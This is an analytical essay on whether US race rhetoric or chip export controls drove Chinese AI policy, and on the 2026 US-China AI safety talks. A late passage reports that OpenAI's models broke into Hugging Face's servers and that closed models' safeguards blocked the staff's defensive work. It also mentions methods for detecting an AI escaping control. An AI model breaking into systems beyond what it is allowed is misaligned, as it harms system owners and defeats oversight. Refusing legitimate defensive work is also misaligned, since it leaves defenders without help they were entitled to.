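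Many Chinese readers agreed with Liu. Several business news sites, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically, and online commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down. Zhang argues that this reaction marks a real change among Chinese technologists, who until recently thought they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. Political analysts in Beijing had always looked for a coordinated plot against China behind American statements. They tend to attribute what American executives say to financial motives, and miss how sincerely some of them believe it. At a conference in Seoul that summer, a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years asked, "It's this straightforward?" when Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning that democracies should lead in AI because it will be so powerful.

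Zhang's evidence is one viral post, its comments and some conversations. People who comment on a popular post mostly agree with it, and censors may have removed some dissenting comments. But this is the best sign so far that American words, as well as American policies, are changing minds in China. The people changing their minds are engineers, who do not make policy, though a scientist did brief the Politburo on AI in 2025.

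## Whether words or chip controls moved Beijing

If American talk has pushed China towards a race, Chinese policy should have changed after American statements, not only after American restrictions. The effects of the two are hard to separate because almost every year since 2016 has brought new American technology, restrictions and warnings about China. Putting the events in order at least rules out supposed causes that came after the policy changes.

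| Date | Possible cause | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to May 2017 | AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players; the White House published AI strategy papers | Adopted a national AI plan in July 2017 |
| April 2018 to December 2020 | Washington restricted sales to ZTE, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC | Set up a second national chip fund in October 2019 |
| October 2022 | Washington restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools | Required licences for gallium and germanium exports from August 2023; set up a third chip fund in May 2024 |
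| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | The Politburo called for general AI in April 2023 |
| June to November 2024 | Aschenbrenner, Altman, Amodei and a congressional commission urged America to race or stay ahead | No obvious response |
| December 2024 | Washington tightened the chip controls | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US the next day |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | Held a Politburo session on AI in April and published AI Plus in August |
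| July 2025 | Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again; the commerce secretary spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" | Told companies to avoid the H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China | Withheld approval for most imports |

The best-known American essays came too late to explain China's biggest investment in chips. Beijing set up its third chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), in May 2024, a few weeks before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness".

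The order of events can't prove what caused Beijing to act, though. The Politburo held its session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America.

### Before the companies' warnings

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,000 years ago. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two papers on AI, one of them a strategy for funding research.

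China's 2017 plan gives foreign strategies as a reason for acting, though it doesn't mention AlphaGo. It says that the major developed countries see AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, and are hurrying to publish plans. So American words probably helped move Beijing at least once. But the Obama papers were hardly race rhetoric, since they were mostly about research, jobs and safety, and a government can copy a rival's plan without feeling threatened by it.

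China's effort to make its own chips is older still. The first national chip fund dates from 2014, before AlphaGo and any American restriction on Chinese AI. The effort became more urgent in April 2018, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts and nearly put it out of business. Six weeks later Xi told a meeting of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He didn't name ZTE, but his audience would have had it in mind. In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, a much bigger company, on a list of firms that Americans could not supply without a licence.

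The sizes of China's chip funds give a rough idea of how much difference this pressure made. The first had about 139 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, had 204 billion, an increase of 47 per cent. But China's economy had also grown by about half in those five years, so the ZTE and Huawei cases had no clear effect on the second fund's size. The third fund was 69 per cent bigger than the second, while the economy had grown by less than 40 per cent, as one would expect if the controls of October 2022 had alarmed Beijing. But the increase could also reflect the release of ChatGPT at almost the same time as the controls, or the longer period the third fund has to spend its money.

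### What the controls did

The Huawei listing failed at first. Companies argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. So in 2020 the Trump administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that lets Washington restrict goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, then had to stop supplying Huawei.

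On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same rule to AI chips for all of China. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from servicing them in Chinese factories without a licence. According to Lawfare, the aim was to freeze Chinese processor production at roughly the level leading manufacturers had reached in the mid-2010s.

Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. Washington banned those sales in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chip exports in its last days, and the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025.

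People disagree about how well the chip controls worked. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent. By one account, exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that the difference in compute between China and the West was "night and day", and that the head of DeepSeek would name compute as his main obstacle. A few months later, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, apparently told investors that compute was his main obstacle.

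Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that DeepSeek showed the chip controls had failed, either because it didn't need American chips or because it had obtained banned ones. But DeepSeek said it trained the model behind R1 on H800s, one of the weaker chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A good model trained on legally bought American chips doesn't show that DeepSeek could do without them or that the controls leaked.

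Cold War export controls have a longer record. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, which made it harder to enforce, and that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. American controls on China have grown in much the same way.

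Controls can slow China's AI and speed up its chip industry at the same time. A Chinese company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips will train smaller models this year, and it will also buy chips from Huawei. Phenomenal World thinks the controls may well have encouraged Chinese innovation more than they held it back. That may be right about chips, but Liang's complaints about compute suggest it is wrong about the most advanced models, at least so far.

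### How Beijing explained its responses

In March 2023, five months after the chip controls, Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Xi seldom criticises the United States by name, and his complaint was about its actions, not how it described AI.

China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium that July. The Commerce Ministry said they were not aimed at any country, but a former vice-minister of commerce told a state newspaper that they were only the start of China's countermeasures and that more would follow if the technology restrictions got tighter. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened those restrictions, Beijing banned exports of the same metals to the United States.

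Sullivan thinks Beijing scaled its responses to the American action. He calls the first mineral restrictions "quite manageable" and says the Biden team deliberately limited its controls to a few technologies. When Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent in 2025, China used its control of rare earths, metals that many industries need, far more aggressively. Sullivan is defending his own policy, but his account fits what happened. Race rhetoric doesn't explain the change in China's response, because American executives were warning about China throughout.

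Chinese officials have cited foreign AI plans and American restrictions as reasons for their actions. But no Chinese ministry is known to have cited an essay by Altman or Amodei as the reason for an AI programme. When ministries responded to American companies in 2026, they protested or threatened to retaliate against new restrictions.

### Words that did change policy

The clearest case of American words affecting Chinese policy involves the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again in July after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained on CNBC that America would not sell China its best chips, or even its third best, but would sell enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

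In China the word "addicted" recalls the opium that foreign traders, backed by British gunships, sold there in the nineteenth century. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". According to Engadget's summary of that report, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, three agencies responded by pushing harder for companies to use Chinese chips: the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Together they have a great deal of influence over what Chinese technology companies buy.

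In public, the regulator instead cited alleged security risks in the H20, which it summoned Nvidia to explain on 31 July. The reasons, as China Daily (2025) reported them, were that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions and that American experts had said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" (hidden means of access), Fortune (2025) reported. By mid-August the authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

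Both explanations could be true, and both would be convenient for a government that wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* points out that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years. Lutnick probably made officials act sooner and more firmly on something they already wanted.

Critics of race rhetoric are right that Chinese officials listen and that a careless sentence can have consequences. But Lutnick was a cabinet member explaining the purpose of a policy, so Beijing learned more about American intentions from him than it would from an executive's forecast about AGI.

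### When controls loosened and the talk did not

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the US government loosened its limits on what Nvidia could sell to China, while American politicians and executives kept talking about winning. If Beijing responds mainly to the controls, its push for Chinese chips should have eased then. If it responds mainly to talk of a decisive race to AGI, it should have taken every advanced chip it could get.

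In December 2025 Trump allowed H200 sales to China subject to a 25 per cent tariff collected by the US government, but the first chips did not reach companies in mainland China until August 2026. They went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and to Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

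By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips had piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. The stockpile had about 30 times the computing power that DeepSeek reportedly had in May, and enough chips for six of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building in 2025.

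The most likely explanation is that Beijing expected Washington to change its policy again, which it did. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government issued new export rules on 16 November and that Nvidia said the next day it would stop selling H200s in China. Huang had stepped down the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

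Past controls can keep affecting Chinese policy after Washington relaxes them, since a company that has lost its supplier twice will want another even when the first can sell to it again. American critics who hope lifting the controls would undo the damage are probably too optimistic. But Beijing might also have kept the H200s out just to give Huawei a protected market, as it has done for other industries that no foreign government was threatening.

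### Where the controls came from

Chip controls clearly influenced Beijing more than essays did. The companies could still share the blame if their talk of a race led to the controls.

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that two institutions outside the government had the most influence on the controls: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, and CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Congress had set up the commission to study how AI could strengthen national security, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its 2021 report, which ran to about 750 pages, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," as quoted by Transformer. It also called for America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

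Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, remembers realising that America controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Trump administration's treatment of Huawei had just shown that the law allowed Washington to use it. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan were writing reports with similar advice. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. Before taking office, the administration had told its staff to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment.

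Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100, and China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made them more determined. In September, Sullivan went beyond the commission's target, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says the strongest technical evidence that compute mattered so much was a 2020 paper on scaling laws. Amodei wrote it with colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors fall fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data to train a bigger model. If that continued, whoever had the most chips would be able to build the best models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a few months later, was further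 evidence. Buchanan says this was enough to convince him and others who would soon join the administration.

Amodei therefore helped bring about the controls, but with a technical paper about language models, years before he wrote publicly about an entente against China. Chhabra's career also complicates the idea that companies sold the policy to the government. Several former officials describe him as a key architect of the controls, and he joined Anthropic only afterwards. When Anthropic asks Washington to tighten the controls, it is partly repeating what Chhabra already believed before he worked there.

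The commission is a better case for the critics. It described AI as a contest with China, industry was well represented on it, and at least one of its staff went on to work on the controls. If its report counts as race rhetoric, then race rhetoric contributed to the controls, though it was probably not essential. Sullivan says that the Biden administration built on a method the first Trump administration had pioneered when it got the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. That happened before the commission published its final report.

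The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to researchers worried about dangerous AI, who had suggested restricting compute to govern the technology anywhere. In 2021 and 2022, American policymakers turned the idea against China specifically. The essay attributes this to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. There is less evidence that this belief had much influence so early. According to Transformer, which is also critical of the controls, officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which came out after the first controls.

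Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Biden officials had privately been "unusually blunt" that every move was meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and that this was why they had applied the chip controls. The article is good evidence of how senior officials saw their policy in January 2025, after two years of excitement about ChatGPT. It is often cited as proof that the race drove Biden's policy, but it is weaker evidence of what officials thought in early 2022, when Biden approved the policy, and it doesn't show that companies had persuaded them. Officials could also want to beat China in AI without thinking that the winner would take everything, and the article predicts that the race won't have a single winner.

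The later rounds of controls mostly responded to problems with the earlier ones. Nvidia's weaker chips led to the October 2023 rule. Reports that TSMC might unknowingly have made chips for Huawei led to closer scrutiny of chip factories. Fears of smuggling through the Gulf led to the worldwide licensing system. Republicans in Congress wanted the administration to go further. Nvidia and the American makers of chipmaking machines lobbied against the controls, so the companies with the most money at stake in 2023 and 2024 tried to stop the measures that Beijing resented most. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an "action-reaction dynamic" between the two governments, which is how a security dilemma usually works.

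### Whether the aim was military

The Biden administration gave different reasons for restricting the chips. Buchanan says officials cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking, both of which require a lot of computing. He says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". If so, Washington might have imposed them even if nobody had talked about a race to AGI.

By this argument, a narrower ban on sales to the Chinese military would not have worked. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the military access to the best commercial technology. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that American controls could not effectively separate the military from commercial buyers, so Washington restricted sales to the whole country.

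The Cairo Review essay replies that Americans misunderstand military-civil fusion, and that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models have little or nothing to do with the army. But a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200 chips in October 2026 while it was on an American blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase supports the officials' worry but also suggests that the controls weren't very good at keeping chips from the army.

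Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military rationale for the chip controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He told The Wire China that China's army would use AI if it wanted to, with or without the H20, and that the controls were really about economic competition. He has a point, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand chips and could probably get them through smugglers. A ban on sales to the whole country is a poor way to stop that, but it works well to keep anyone there from collecting the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train and run the most advanced AI.

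The two aims overlapped. Sullivan says that even before ChatGPT he and his colleagues had "conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that they wanted a lead in AI particularly for national security. The military justification was sincere enough, but it explains the breadth of the controls only if they also believed that AI in general would be very powerful. That belief came more from the technology's progress than from anything executives had said about China.

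### The missile gap

The Cold War shows how a false claim about a rival can help start a race. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. In 1958, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop warned that the Soviets might have 1,000 ICBMs to America's 70 by 1961, and as many as 2,000 to America's 130 by 1963.

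In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" takes these figures from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and had himself believed the Soviets were ahead. The US Army and Navy had doubted this, but the people pressing for more missiles ignored them.

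The Soviet lead in ICBMs was imaginary in 1961. The United States kept building ICBMs and had 1,054 by 1967, but the Soviet Union overtook it around 1970 and had more than 1,500 by 1972.

This looks much like the process that critics of AI companies describe. Alarmed experts and politicians overstated a threat, America built weapons to meet it, and its rival then built more. The Soviets were reacting to American missiles rather than newspaper columns, so this would be an example of the indirect route.

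The missile gap isn't a perfect example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the false belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, whereas no Chinese leader has boasted of an AGI programme. The Kennedy administration also kept building after it learned the truth in 1961, so the mistake can't explain the whole American build-up. And the Soviets had other reasons to catch up. America was far stronger when they had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do that to them again.

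The delay is also a reason not to draw conclusions too soon. In 1963, two years after the missile gap had turned out to be false, the Soviet missile force showed little sign of the build-up that followed. China had no visible crash programme for AGI two years after the American essays of 2024, but it could still start one.

### The German bomb

In June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build the atomic bomb that Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists in America feared. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Germany's nuclear physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. America continued its own project, which cost 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in 1944.

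Germany never became the rival the Americans feared. The Germans didn't know how large the American project was, and they could not have matched it anyway. Instead, American work helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole the bomb's design and which tested its own bomb in 1949. The Bulletin essay argues that the Soviets could not have done this so soon without the American project.

The theft is the part most relevant to AI. By stealing model weights from a large American effort to build AGI, China could take a shortcut to something Beijing had not planned to build. This could happen even if Chinese leaders believed nothing American executives said. In other ways the comparison is poor, because the Manhattan Project was secret and the AI companies advertise their progress.

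The Bulletin essay doesn't blame the scientists for starting in 1942, given how little they knew. But in late 1944 American investigators found German papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. Kennedy's missile programme also continued after its original justification proved wrong. If American companies and officials behave the same way, proof that China is not racing to AGI might not slow them much.

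### Evidence that could decide it

The best test would be a major change in Chinese policy that came after an American speech but without any new restriction. Such cases are rare. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI published its report on 19 November 2024, and Washington tightened the chip controls on 2 December. Beijing then quickly banned exports of metals in response to the controls, not the proposal.

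What China does matters as well as when it does it. An order to pool the country's best chips for one huge training run would be better evidence of a race to AGI than more money for chip factories. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong offer a small test. If Beijing let them in now that Nvidia has stopped selling, and sent most of them to one or two AI laboratories, its leaders would have started to value speed over self-reliance.

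Internal documents would be better evidence still. Chinese officials and researchers write confidential reports for senior leaders, and some of these must discuss American AI. A report that merely summarised an Altman essay would prove little, since scholars in Shanghai publish such summaries openly. If a leader had approved a report that cited Altman's claims about AGI as a reason to start a programme, that would be strong evidence for the direct route. A similar report that cited the October 2022 controls instead would support the indirect route. Historians could not check many of their ideas about how Moscow had seen the American missile build-up until Soviet archives opened in the 1990s.

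## What happened to cooperation on AI safety

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026. Critics of race rhetoric count this gap among its harms. But in May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume talks, in the same week that Anthropic published its plan for locking in an American lead. Inside the United States, opponents of AI safety rules have cited China in their arguments for years, with mixed success.

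### Geneva and the two-year gap

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists, who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Washington refused to trade chips for promises about safety, and Singer thinks it should keep refusing.

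One agreement followed in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either leader, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and they set up no way to verify compliance. After Trump took office, a second round of talks never made it onto the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

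Race rhetoric doesn't explain this timing well. Altman's *Washington Post* piece and Amodei's entente proposal appeared between the Geneva and Lima meetings, and the leaders still reached their agreement in Lima. Three days later, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The rhetoric was at least as strong in 2026, when the talks resumed.

The change of government fits the dates better. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and dozens of other countries signed. An administration that would not sign a mild statement alongside France and Canada was unlikely to seek safety talks with China, whatever AI companies were saying. But Vance also warned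 in Paris about authoritarian regimes that use stolen AI, so the China argument was part of his case against regulation.

Trade disputes were another obstacle. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the fights over tariffs and rare earths in spring 2025 as "dizzying, neck-to-neck confrontations". The two countries spent the six months before the 2026 summit backing away from them. Washington relaxed some chip controls, and Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earths until November 2026. The trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, then revived the AI talks. This suggests that better trade relations made the AI talks possible, and that another trade war could end them.

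Taiwan is a less convincing explanation. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. But Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons only four months later, so the dispute doesn't seem to have spread to AI.

### Why the talks resumed

Singer thinks a useful conversation became possible in 2026 because both sides had begun to take the most extreme risks seriously. Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent was warning American banks about attacks and described "a step change in the power of one large language model". In China, the Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

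Chinese experts had also been asking for talks. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos as an example of why governments needed to manage general-purpose AI.

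The same models gave Americans a reason to talk about winning. Anthropic wanted to protect the lead Mythos represented, and Bessent wanted to stop criminals from getting anything like it. If fear of new capabilities produced both the race rhetoric and the diplomacy, their increasing together doesn't show that the rhetoric was harmless. The talks might have started earlier or gone further without the rhetoric.

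Bessent said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails. Anthropic makes the same argument about negotiating from strength. But by most estimates the US was further ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed. Fudan's analysts read his remarks in almost the opposite way, as a first public admission that China had become a peer whose cooperation America needed.

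### What each government says they agreed

Bessent gave the fullest account of the Beijing summit of 13–15 May. He told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue but not its subject. Bessent's focus on non-state actors avoided the question of what the two governments might do to each other with AI, which would have been much harder to discuss.

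Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Bessent met He Lifeng in New York in the week of 21 September, and China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI (the first of the new series), as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

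Xi was in the United States that same week, for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The Chinese version refers simply to AI. The White House called it "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed a new one. An American could easily misread this as an agreement to discuss machines far more capable than people.

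Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that they talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

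In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails or the AI Dialogue, which was due to meet again that month.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
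| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next "by November", and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November", and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | More communication on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

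The account of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

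September's incident channel is the most concrete result, because both governments described it in nearly the same words. They didn't say what counts as an incident or who would take the call. A hotline also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which may make such refusals less likely.

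### What they left out

Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It proposed five things the two countries could agree on: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a working group on slowing development with a date for its next meeting, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents about losing control of AI. The governments announced the emergency line and a date for more talks, but no definition, no working group on the pace of development and no promise to share research. They published separate lists of what they had agreed to instead of a joint statement.

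Chips are one reason the talks stayed shallow. Neither government has answered Lizzi Lee's question of what cooperation would look like while America restricts China's compute. In September, one of Xi's main requests was for looser chip controls. Fudan's analysts call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks. They think an American who says the risks are shared while blocking chip sales isn't quite serious. Singer and many other Americans see no contradiction, because a country can agree with a rival on how to test models for biological weapons without helping it build better ones.

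In a post that many took as a statement of Beijing's terms for September, China's state television also said the two sides must first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. It then attacked Anthropic and asked why China should restrict its models before America had investigated its own companies and submitted them to outside audits. The people who wrote about the talks had evidently noticed Anthropic's campaign against Chinese AI. But the broadcaster's first demand is close to what Americans such as Singer want, and the think tank was ready to start from it.

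Xiao had advised against new restrictions just before talks, but the Commerce Department announced some on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xi didn't cancel, and he still called for coordination on safety. He was apparently more willing to talk than she had feared, although the meeting's vague outcome is consistent with her warning.

Meanwhile, China and the United States were each forming their own group of partner countries. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Some Americans saw the organisation as a reply to Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain initiative. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese organisation, warned against safety measures that would deny countries technology. Amodei and Altman addressed the same session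 and asked for shared rules. Amodei suggested a global ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify one another's promises. Eleven days earlier, he had published his proposal for joint pacing, which included a demand for tighter chip controls, and Beijing had already dismissed it as fear-mongering.

### People who talk to the other side

Transformer published one account of how US race talk affected people arguing for AI safety inside China. In July 2025 Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for guardrails.

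This is the most direct evidence that race rhetoric hurts safety advocates in China. It is plausible, because anyone who proposes restraint in Beijing has to explain why America wouldn't take advantage of it. But it is a single remark by an unnamed person, who was complaining about the Action Plan, a US government document that AI companies had lobbied to shape but had not written. If the plan silenced Chinese safety advocates, it didn't do so for long. A year later, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the same conference to AI safety, and by November the Party journal *Qiushi* was publishing a warning about human survival.

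In the United States, the best-known case is Bernie Sanders' appearance with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing", and Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

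Within a few days, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. The attacks on Sanders had not made such talks impossible for the administration. Steve Daines, a Republican senator, was preparing to lead a bipartisan delegation to Shanghai and Beijing at about the same time. Perhaps only politicians with a reputation for toughness can meet Chinese officials without political damage, as people used to say of Richard Nixon. If so, race rhetoric affects who can propose cooperation more than whether it happens. Who proposes it still matters, because Sanders wanted regulation and Bessent did not.

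Unofficial exchanges continued during the gap, including rounds of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from several countries. In April 2026 three American specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. They included Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who worked on the National Security Council, and Mark Beall, who used to direct AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) says the group's most substantive conversations took place in hallways, over meals and in private meetings.

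Such people can travel to China without anyone doubting their loyalty, but ordinary researchers may find it harder. Xiao says that Chinese and American scientists have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they worry a good-faith technical discussion could cause them trouble with travel or academic exchanges later. She proposes meeting online or in third countries. This damage would be easy to miss, since nobody records the conferences that young engineers decide not to attend. It is also hard to blame on rhetoric in particular, because visa rules and security laws in both countries would discourage people even if executives stopped talking about China.

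The July incident at Hugging Face shows what researchers could lose. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, staff tried to defend the servers with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open Chinese model from Zhipu instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cited the incident to the Security Council as an argument for open models. Xiao uses it to argue that the United States and China need each other when AI goes wrong.

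### The case against deregulating to win

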